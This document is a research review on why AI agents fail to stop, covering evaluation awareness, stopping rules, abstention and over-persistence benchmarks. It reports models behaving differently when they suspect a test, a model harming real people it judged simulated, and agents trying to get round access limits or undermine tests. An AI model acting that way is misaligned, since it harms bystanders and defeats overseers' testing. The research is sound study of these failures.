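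The model needs some idea of the date. Suppose its training data end in January 2026, its developers release it in July 2026, and people use it evenly over the following year. The average conversation takes place in January 2027. If the model treats the latest events it knows about as current, it will be a year behind on average, and 18 months behind by the end.

The model may also place its own cutoff too early. People keep writing about events for years, so when developers collect the training data, the last few months have received only a fraction of their eventual coverage. A model trained on little text about those months may treat them as the future, though this reasoning doesn't show how large the error will be.

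Developers can put the current date in the prompt, but this only helps if the model treats the date as real. In text written before 2026, a scene set in 2027 is usually a forecast, a piece of fiction or an invented example. A model trained on such text therefore has some reason to treat the date 2027 as a sign that a situation is not real, even when the year really is 2027. In one incident, a model detected that the date 2026 was unfamiliar but wrongly treated it as proof of a simulation.

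A search tool can supply recent news, but a model that suspects it is in a simulation may decide that the news is simulated too. Training on examples with later dates might help, although the models that Barzdukas and colleagues trained on questions from one year still refused questions from the next.

### Telling a test from real use

Language models often do notice one change in conditions, the one between a test and real use. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

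Considering that something might be a test is weaker than believing it is one, but researchers who measure this *evaluation awareness* may count even tentative remarks. For example, the grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) include "this might be a test".

A high rate in tests is also weak evidence that a model can tell tests from real use, unless the rate in real use is much lower. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked about each transcript, in several different wordings, whether it came from a test. It summarised the answers using AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each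 of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones.

But the models also mistook a lot of real use for testing. In one part of the study, six models judged transcripts of real work with coding agents and answered "test" about half the time. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of tests and half of real sessions, and 100 of every 100,000 sessions are tests. It will suspect 96 tests and 49,950 real sessions, so only about one suspicion in 520 will be correct. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different models and methods, but it shows how a model can notice almost every test and still usually be wrong when it suspects one.

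The answers also depended on the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work tasks. It almost never said the motive was to measure the model when asked to choose between that and getting a practical task done, but it identified the same transcripts as tests about 90% of the time or more when asked where they came from.

Some of models' apparent skill at telling tests from real use comes from recognising a format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in 37 open-weight models. They found that 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. They then varied format and purpose independently, so that a real request might look like an exam question and a test might look like a casual message. The best score fell to 0.622. One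 of Google's Gemma models fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is about chance, because it classified nearly everything in a benchmark format as a test.

Larger models may use better evidence. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models rely mostly on surface patterns, and that models reason more about the situation itself as they approach 12 billion parameters.

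A model may also distinguish a test from real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in each of six open-weight models that separates real users' prompts from test prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. Yet when they gave the models questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The strength of the pattern on a given prompt also poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it has not noticed one.

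### What noticing a test shows

In the two models whose training stages Heidari and colleagues could compare, the internal distinction was already present after pre-training, and supervised fine-tuning strengthened it. Its early presence is unsurprising, since text on the internet contains many exams, benchmarks and discussions of AI testing. A model that recognises a test is therefore recognising something familiar, and that ability may not help it with a situation it has seen no examples of. For example, the robot would still throw away the broken glass even if it had learned to tell the company's practice rooms from customers' homes by the wallpaper.

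Noticing a test has no single, predictable effect on behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical had little effect on most models but raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The study found only weak relationships among how well a model detected tests, how much its behaviour changed and how easily researchers could control the effect.

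Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test shaped what the model did in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it looks safer in testing than it is. If it is less careful because it thinks nothing real is at stake, it becomes dangerous when it mistakes real use for a test.

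In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, acted against real people outside the exercise and described them as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined how much evidence the model would have needed to recognise its error. They restarted it from a summary of its earlier work, with simulated tools, and added facts to the summary suggesting that one of its targets was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. In some runs they let it continue the task, and in others they asked it about the situation.

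After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the evaluation. But even after 16 additions, it continued in every run. A failure to detect the change could explain its behaviour when the summary contained few of these facts. It doesn't explain the runs with 16 additions well, unless the model recognises the change only when asked. That is possible, because the models in the study often continued without considering whether they might harm anyone. Results like those of *EvalDetectBench* therefore show what a model can detect when asked, which may be much more than it detects while working on a task.

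Järviniemi and colleagues also found that every model they tested sometimes gave an invalid reason for its answer when asked whether the person was real. Mythos 5, for example, often inferred that an AI agent maintained a software project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning, all of which supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. A model that was merely bad at telling the difference should sometimes have made the opposite mistake.

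## Why rewarding completion teaches no rule for stopping

A system that detects a change in conditions, as Mythos 5 usually did when asked, still needs a stopping rule. Ordinary training provides little incentive to learn one, because something outside the policy usually ends a training run and stopping early usually earns no reward.

### Starting, acting and ending

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave a precise description of activities that last for many steps, such as opening a door. They call such an activity an *option* and define it by three parts:

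- an *initiation set*, the situations in which the option may start;
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a *termination condition* β, which gives the probability β(s) that the option ends on reaching situation s.

An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its termination condition is met when the door is open. For an option that docks a robot with its battery charger, the designer might write a policy only for situations where the charger is in sight, and set the termination condition β to 1 both when the robot has docked and whenever the charger is out of sight. The option then ends when it succeeds and also when the robot leaves the conditions the policy was written for. An option can also time out if its termination condition can depend on how long it has been running.

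For the tidying robot, a suitable option would start only in ordinary untidy rooms, and β would be 1 when the floor is clear or police tape is across the door. But the company's training shapes only the policy. The company chooses the room for each practice run, and a program ends the run once the floor is clear or ten minutes have passed, so the robot never has to judge whether to start or stop. In Sutton and colleagues' framework, the end of an episode (one practice run) also ends any option in progress. A robot with a useless termination condition would therefore do as well in practice runs as a robot with a good one.

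A customer's home may have no program to end the run, so the robot keeps acting. The policy could learn to stop acting only if doing nothing sometimes scored better in training than carrying on.

### Endings from outside

Training for language-model agents often works the same way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reviews methods for training teams of agents in which one model, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others. It found no method that directly trained the orchestrator's decision to stop. Runs ended when an outside check confirmed the answer or after a fixed number of steps. The review covers only public material, so developers may have unpublished methods that train this decision.

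A time limit can also teach an agent to pursue goals it cannot reach. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed this on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. The agent lost 1 point for each move and none for staying still, and every episode ended after three steps. An agent that could not observe the remaining time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time. When the agent could observe the remaining time, it learned to stay still if it could not reach a goal before the episode ended.

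The first agent's mistake came from how it estimated the value of each cell. It valued a cell next to the 50-point goal at 49. For a cell further away, it averaged over cases where the episode continued and cases where the time ran out:

v = 2/3 × (−1 + 0.99 × v_next) + 1/3 × (−1),

where v_next is the value of the best neighbouring cell and 0.99 slightly discounts later rewards. This gives about 31 for a cell two moves from the goal, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. But an agent four moves away cannot arrive in three steps, and trying would cost it 3 points. The agent that learned to stay still had both a stop signal, the remaining time, and a reward that made pointless moves costly.

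Designers sometimes want a behaviour, such as walking or hopping, to continue beyond the length of its training episodes. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot in episodes of only 200 steps, using a method that treats the time limit as an interruption rather than the end of the task. The robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, but this training did not teach it to stop when hopping was no longer wanted.

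### The token that ends a text

A language model can end its text by producing a special token, and it learns when to do so from examples. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, studied what small networks learned from such examples. One of their tasks used strings of nested brackets, which may end at any point where every bracket has been closed. All the training strings were long, so the networks had no evidence that a string could also end at earlier points where every bracket was closed.

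The networks had not learned to stop where a string could end, but their internal states still contained information about where that was. A simple classifier trained to read those states identified the possible endings with 90% to 97% accuracy, even in strings ten times longer than those in training.

Learning to predict the end also made the networks worse at continuing. On the longer strings, they scored between 0.60 and 0.68 at closing brackets correctly, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for networks trained without the end token. Newman and colleagues suggest that the networks trained with the token tracked their position in the string to predict its end, and that this tracking stopped working beyond the lengths seen in training. Models in tests of this kind usually end too early, so a poorly learned stopping rule can make a model stop too early or too late.

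Current agents also often stop early. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped working on long tasks after using 21% of their budget. In two benchmarks, the agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not they were still making progress. The last submission before stopping was a new best 26% and 30% of the time, compared with 47% and 44% for other submissions in the same runs.

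These agents seem to have learned to stop when they hand in work, so an agent that cannot finish its task may never reach that point. Training in which handing in work ends the episode would naturally produce this behaviour, although the study did not measure its cause.

### What a small chance of success is worth

Suppose a coding agent has a 2% chance of completing a task. Success pays 1, and everything else pays 0, including an honest report that the task cannot be done. The expected reward for continuing is

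0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02,

which is more than the 0 for stopping. The same is true for any chance above zero. If an honest stop pays 0.1 and the agent must choose between stopping and trying, stopping wins by 0.1 to 0.02. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%.

However, an agent can often try first and report honestly afterwards. Trying then has an expected reward of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118, which is again higher than the reward for stopping at once. The reward for honesty encourages the agent to admit failure at the end, but not to stop early.

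A cost per step can change this. If q is the chance that one more attempt succeeds, s the payment for an honest stop and c the cost of the attempt, another attempt is worthwhile only if

q × (1 − s) > c.

Here the left side is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. If an attempt takes 20 steps and each step reduces the reward by 0.001, c is 0.02, so the agent does better to stop immediately.

*CaRT* (2025) makes stopping an explicit action in this way. After each piece of information, the agent chooses whether to continue or stop, and its reward for stopping at step t is the score of the resulting answer multiplied by γ^t. If γ is 0.99, ten extra steps reduce the reward by about 10%. In one example, an agent questions a patient until it decides that another model has enough information to make a diagnosis. The reward still depends on a correct diagnosis, so if no diagnosis is possible, the agent gets no reward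 no matter when it stops.

Harm affects the calculation only if the reward measures it. Suppose the coding agent's next attempt has a 5% chance of deleting someone's files, which that person would count as a loss of 10. With that loss included and no reward for stopping, the attempt is worth 0.02 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.48. If the training reward checks only whether the program works, the attempt still has an expected reward of 0.02. A uniform penalty per step doesn't correct the omission, because it is the same for harmful and harmless steps.

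Making stopping more attractive can also produce a model that stops too often. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on a small Qwen model with school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of p − λ(1 − p). This is zero when λ = p/(1 − p), which is about 2.34 at the model's accuracy before training.

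Abstaining gave a higher average reward than answering once the penalty passed a threshold. With a penalty of a quarter of that threshold, the model abstained on only 1% to 3% of problems after training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94% of problems, so passing the threshold was not enough to make it abstain on most of them. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. It would have earned more reward by answering the easy problems and abstaining on the hard ones, but training changed its general tendency to answer instead. These runs lasted only 100 steps, and a larger model or longer training might have learned to separate the problems.

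### Questions without an answer

Most tests of language models give no credit for declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. Under that scoring, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

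OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. If only correct answers count, the older model scores two points higher. If each error also subtracts a point, the newer model scores −4 per 100 questions and the older one scores −51.

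Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and abstain otherwise. Their argument concerns benchmarks, which influence training because developers want their models to score well on them.

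The proof assumes that some answer is correct. If a question has no answer and every response scores 0, training on it favours neither guessing nor abstaining. The model may then keep guessing out of habit, because guessing was rewarded on answerable questions.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did so 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave definite final answers.

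These two models learned to reason by imitating other models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward. Another model, Tülu 3, provides more direct evidence because researchers could compare versions from each stage of its training. Its abstention got worse after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the clear reward for correct answers caused this. Adding instructions about when to abstain improved results for both reasoning and ordinary models, so at least some of the failures did not come from an inability to recognise the problem.

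*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on school mathematics problems from which a necessary number had been removed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on the altered problems, compared with 1,226 on the originals. In 95.5% of its responses it expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average by about the second step of its reasoning, yet it abstained from answering only 16.5% of the problems. GPT-4o, which does not write out such long reasoning, abstained on 46.9% and used about 200 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 55.7%, so training a model to reason need not make it worse at abstaining.

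Fan and colleagues attribute the long responses to training that rewards correct answers without limiting length enough. They also found that this behaviour transfers easily between models. After they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it wrote longer answers and abstained less often on the altered mathematics problems.

Later work also suggests that models can recognise a problem and still not stop. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models keep reasoning after they identify what information is missing. It proposes rewarding models for reasoning efficiently about whether a task contains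 everything needed to solve it.

Changing the reward can improve how even a small model handles unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters for abstaining on such questions and correctly identifying what was missing. The model became competitive with much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions and continued to do well on answerable ones.

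### Acting when the task is missing

An agent may continue even when its instructions contain no task. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested this in simulated household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They took 400 situations from partly completed runs and replaced each task description with "xxxx", leaving the action history, current observation and available actions unchanged. They told the models that they could ask a clarifying question instead of acting, and collected ten responses per situation from each of five models.

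The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model took an ordinary action.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

Models acted more often when the next step was obvious. For example, an agent that has picked up an object and walked to a closed safe might open the safe. In such ALFWorld situations, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, destination or procedure. The corresponding figures in ScienceWorld were 60.2% and 1.8%.

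Some of these actions may be reasonable, such as opening a safe, which could be useful for many tasks and is easy to undo. Buying a product is harder to justify. In one WebShop run, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the prompt did not state the user's goal. It then reasoned that grey must be the right colour for a curtain because it had already selected grey, and bought the curtain. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stated that the task was missing in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions. Another model classified all 920 as dependent on details of the missing task.

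The researchers also ran complete episodes with unclear tasks, for example by removing the rule for which of two boxes an object belonged in. Agents could ask for the missing information, but they asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 episodes. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 84% of ScienceWorld episodes with the full task and 52% with the unclear one. In 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with the full task and failed with the unclear one, it never asked. Guessing worked better in ALFWorld, where the shortened task often still named the object and its destination. GPT-5.6-Sol asked nothing there and succeeded in 90% of episodes.

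### How fine-tuning can weaken the influence of the task

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on demonstrations may contribute to this behaviour. Suppose a recorded agent selects a blue shirt and then buys it. A model can predict the purchase by checking that the user wanted a blue shirt, or by learning that a purchase usually follows the selection of a colour. Both methods fit the demonstration, so training need not favour checking what the user wanted.

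To see what training does, they fine-tuned seven models on demonstrations with complete task descriptions and measured the models' *attention*. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it produces the next one, and an attention weight measures how strongly it draws on a particular token. They averaged the attention weights from response tokens to task description tokens. Over 800 training updates, attention to the task generally fell, while attention to the current observation rose.

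This is limited evidence that the models relied less on the task. Tokens after the task description can carry information about it, so a model may use the task indirectly while attending less to its original words. The researchers therefore also tested behaviour by replacing the task with one that made the recorded next action unsuitable, then measuring how often the model still took that action. For example, if the recorded agent selected blue and the new task was to select red, selecting blue would count as persistence.

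Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. For Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, it went from 2.6% before training to 11.1% after 20 updates and 42.9% after 800. The starting figure may be low partly because unreadable responses counted as not repeating the action, and an untrained model may not follow the required format. But the rise after update 20 is harder to explain this way. The exception was Qwen3-4B in WebShop, where persistence fell from 10.0% to 8.6%.

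The researchers tried reinforcement learning only on Qwen3-4B, where it had a similar effect. After 200 updates, persistence rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop.

Using demonstrations to teach a model to repeat the task before acting did not prevent the problem. Persistence still increased during this training, and attention to the task fell. One model trained this way correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. However, the tests measured only the next action, and an agent could sometimes correct its mistake later.

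### A penalty for ignoring the task

Liu and colleagues propose a change to fine-tuning called *Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood* (TPNLL). Negative log-likelihood is higher when the model assigns a response a lower probability. TPNLL compares this value for the same recorded response under its original task and under a similar one. If the model uses the task, the response should usually be less likely when the task changes.

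Let L_original and L_replacement be the average values per token under the two tasks. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their ratio is

ρ = L_replacement / L_original.

A copy of the model from before fine-tuning supplies the starting ratio ρ₀ for each example. The training loss is then

L = L_SFT + 0.3 × average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ),

where L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The added penalty is zero unless the ratio falls below its starting value.

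Suppose the values for a response start at 2 under the original task and 3 under the replacement, a ratio of 1.5. If fine-tuning lowered them to 0.5 and 0.6, the model would predict the recorded response much better, but the ratio would fall to 1.2. The added penalty would be 0.3 × log(1.5/1.2), or about 0.07. If the values fell to 0.5 and 1 instead, the ratio would rise to 2 and there would be no penalty.

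The researchers tested TPNLL on types of task or product that were absent from training. Average success across the three environments rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen3-8B gain was clearest in ScienceWorld, where success rose from 25.4% to 32.3% and varied little across three training runs. Its gain in ALFWorld, from 54.9% to 59.4%, was about as large as the variation between ordinary training runs.

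TPNLL also reduced persistence and kept attention to the task higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. The replacement tasks had to be similar to the originals. With random replacements, success was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the recorded response was already so unlikely under an unrelated task that the model learned little from the comparison.

A related reinforcement learning method raised Qwen3-4B's success by 12.7 percentage points in ALFWorld and by about 4 in each of the other environments. Persistence in WebShop fell from 34.8% to 28.4%, still well above the 10.0% before training. These evaluations measured how well models carried out complete, feasible tasks. A model trained with TPNLL might still act when the task is missing, because the method gives no reward for asking a question or stopping.

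## What agents do once they have evidence that they should stop

An agent may start a task that looks clear and solvable, then find out partway that it cannot finish, for example because the file it has to change is locked. *AgentAbstain* distinguishes such cases from those where the request or the list of available tools already shows that the agent should not act. An agent rewarded only for completing tasks has little reason to stop in either case. But when the evidence emerges during the work, researchers can measure how long the agent continues afterwards.

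### Twelve ways to block a repair

*Knowing When to Stop* uses ImpasseBench, a set of 102 bug repairs from ten collections of Python code. Each bug can be fixed in a working environment, but the researchers interfered with the environment in one of twelve ways. The agent can run commands, edit files and hand in its work. Its budget of 80 steps is ample for ordinary work, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or only a temporary one ended within it.

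Six of the faults are persistent and only outside help can remove them, such as a read-only disk or a source file the agent has no permission to change. Three prevent testing, but the agent can still write a repair and report it as untested. Two are temporary and clear after one or two failed calls. In the remaining case, the reported bug is already gone. An agent that gave up at the first error would fail the temporary cases, and one that never gave up would fail the persistent ones.

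To separate reasonable effort from over-persistence, the researchers had to identify the step at which an agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. For each fault, they wrote a card listing the necessary error messages, diagnostic observations and recovery attempts. The agent can't see the card, but a program compares it with the record of the run. For a read-only disk, one explicit error message is enough. For a missing software package, the agent must see the import fail, then try to install the package and fail. For a lost connection to the machine the agent works on, the card requires three failures in a row, because the temporary version of this fault causes only two.

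An agent can't know that threshold, so a few more attempts after a lost connection would be reasonable. But the agents usually made many more than a few. The researchers ran eight models on every applicable combination of task and fault, once with and once without an option to ask a person for help, which gave 19,371 runs. Without the option, 98.6% of runs with a persistent barrier reached sufficient evidence. This took 7.5 steps on average, and the agents then made another 38.9 tool calls. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of the evidence, and 34.0% used up the budget. (These averages leave out a few runs that lacked sufficient evidence with or without the option. Across all runs with a persistent barrier, 33.5% used up the budget.)

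The agents could already end these runs honestly by handing in their work marked as unverified and giving the reason, and about half of the runs ended this way. In one run that did not, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair code in a folder it could not write to. It had sufficient evidence of this by step 13 but made 67 more calls before the budget ran out.

Some of the later calls were unsafe. The researchers searched for a narrow class of unsafe requests, in which an agent tries to get around access limits or undermine the tests, and counted a request even if the system refused it. Without the option to ask for help, 3.8% of runs with a persistent barrier contained one, and the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 18.0%. All these requests came after the agent had enough evidence to stop, but that timing alone shows little because the evidence usually came within the first tenth of the budget. The researchers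 detected no such requests in runs with no fault or a temporary one, which suggests that agents made them because the permitted routes were blocked.

### An option to ask a person

The option was a tool that sends a person a ticket describing the problem and ends the run. The agents also received an instruction to use it for persistent problems they could not fix themselves. They reached sufficient evidence as early as before, but then made 17.5 further calls instead of 38.9. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after the evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The fall in unsafe requests may be partly due to shorter runs, which leave fewer opportunities for them. The tool and the instruction were introduced together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

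The effect differed greatly between models. Apart from the first column of figures, the table covers runs with persistent barriers.

| Model | Bugs fixed with no fault and no option (%) | Budget used up, no option (%) | Budget used up, with option (%) | Calls after evidence, no option | Change in calls with option | Asked for help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | −6.8 | 90.8 |
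| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 | −8.9 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 56.2 | −42.4 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 48.8 | 12.2 | 59.5 | −30.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 25.8 | 66.0 | −30.4 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9 | 87.1 | 13.8 | 67.9 | −45.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 21.9 | −4.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 | −0.9 | 19.7 |

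Coding ability alone did not explain how persistent a model was. The smaller Qwen model fixed the fewest bugs but hardly ever ran out of budget, because it usually submitted unverified work. It also seldom asked for help, so its runs ended without anyone learning what it needed to finish the task.

The researchers therefore gave this model a monitor, a program that watches the tool outputs. For example, if the system refuses an edit and the model then finds that the file belongs to another account and fails to change the permissions, the monitor adds a reminder listing these facts. It also supplies a partly completed ticket, but the model still decides what to do. On 102 new tasks with five kinds of persistent barrier, the model asked for help in 16.3% of runs without the monitor and 42.5% with it. This time the researchers removed the barrier after a request and let the model continue. The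 share of bugs it eventually fixed was 7.6% without the monitor and 21.8% with it.

Most of this gain came from files that the agent could not read or write. When it could not write to a file, it asked for help in 79 of 102 runs with the monitor, compared with 4 without it. Requests for help hardly changed in runs with lost connections, where the monitor sent no reminders because repeated failures alone do not show whether a connection will come back.

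### Stopping too early, or with nothing to do

The option to ask for help also made some agents give up too soon. In one of the temporary faults, the connection fails twice and then recovers. Ten of the 816 runs with the option ended with the agent asking for help and not making the repair. Nine of these were by GPT-5.6 Terra, all among the 15 runs in which its first failed call was an edit. Terra never asked for help in the 87 runs where a command failed first. Terra's success rate across the two temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although the average across all eight models hardly changed.

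The option made almost no difference when the bug was already gone. The correct response was to report this and leave the code unchanged. Agents did so in 10.7% of runs without the option and 11.5% with it. No error message stops the agent in this case, and it can always find something to edit.

An agent that stops in time must also tell whoever takes over what they need to know. GPT-5.6 Terra graded the tickets without being told which model wrote each one, and rated 74.1% as having enough information to act on. Most of the others described the barrier but left out some of what the agent had already done or checked. Terra gave its own tickets the highest marks, so it would be useful to have people grade the tickets too.

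### Judging results useless and searching on

The cards in ImpasseBench cannot show whether an agent recognised what the evidence meant. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked agents what they made of the evidence. Their agents answered questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs, with at most eight actions per question. The researchers made the search tool fail by returning paragraphs that belonged to other questions. In some runs it failed throughout, while in others it recovered after one to three results or began to fail at the third.

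The researchers copied the conversation after a result and asked the agent in the copy whether that result was useful, so that the question would not influence the original run. The seven agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

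Counting how often agents stop does not show what makes them stop. An agent that always answers at the fifth step will seem to respond to five useless results, although it is only counting steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful).

The agent itself judges whether each result is useful or useless. Suppose that after four results, an agent answers in 30% of runs of the first kind and 10% of the second. Δ is 0.2, so a longer streak of useless results makes this agent more likely to stop. For an agent that always answers at the fourth step, Δ is 1 − 1 = 0.

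Δ was slightly negative for all four open-weight models, between −0.11 and −0.02. This could be sensible, because an agent that has found something useful has more to base an answer on. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each further useless result separately. In the three smaller models, it lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised it.

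In case the agents lacked some information, the researchers told them they could answer from memory. This hardly affected two of the small models. A third, Qwen3-8B, stopped earlier but indiscriminately. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.

When told their budget, the small models did answer, but mostly on the last action. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and about doubled their calls to a failing tool, without producing more correct answers. Stating the rule "answer after five useless results in a row" had a partial effect on two of the four open-weight models, raising Δ to 0.08 and 0.09. Showing the small models a running count of useless results left Δ negative. Longer reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop much sooner, but also made it answer too early when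 the tool was about to recover.

All this affected when the agents stopped but had little effect on what prompted them to stop. Enforcing the rule did change this. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, a program outside the model removed every action except answering. This guaranteed that Δ would rise, and it reached between 0.33 and 0.37 in the open-weight models. The more informative results are that success also rose, by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for these models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and that doubling the budget no longer delayed the answers. However, the threshold of five suits tools that recover within three results, and an agent following it may abandon a slower tool just before it recovers.

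Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without help, it followed the evidence to some extent in deciding when to stop, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The researchers tested the Claude models in fewer conditions than the open-weight ones, so it is unclear how far the results about prompts apply to the most capable models.

### Losing a goal by continuing a pattern

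The agents in these studies stay with a task for too long, but agents can also abandon the goal they were given, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, the model's main goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the models were at returning to the main goal. They were more likely to keep high-emission shares they already held than to buy new high-emission shares.

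One possible reason is that the original instructions were by then far back in the context, the text the model can draw on. To test this, the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then tried a context in which the agent had answered every message with random text. The more of these replies the context contained, the worse the models did when they had to act on the main goal. This is some evidence that models continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in their context, though Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive.

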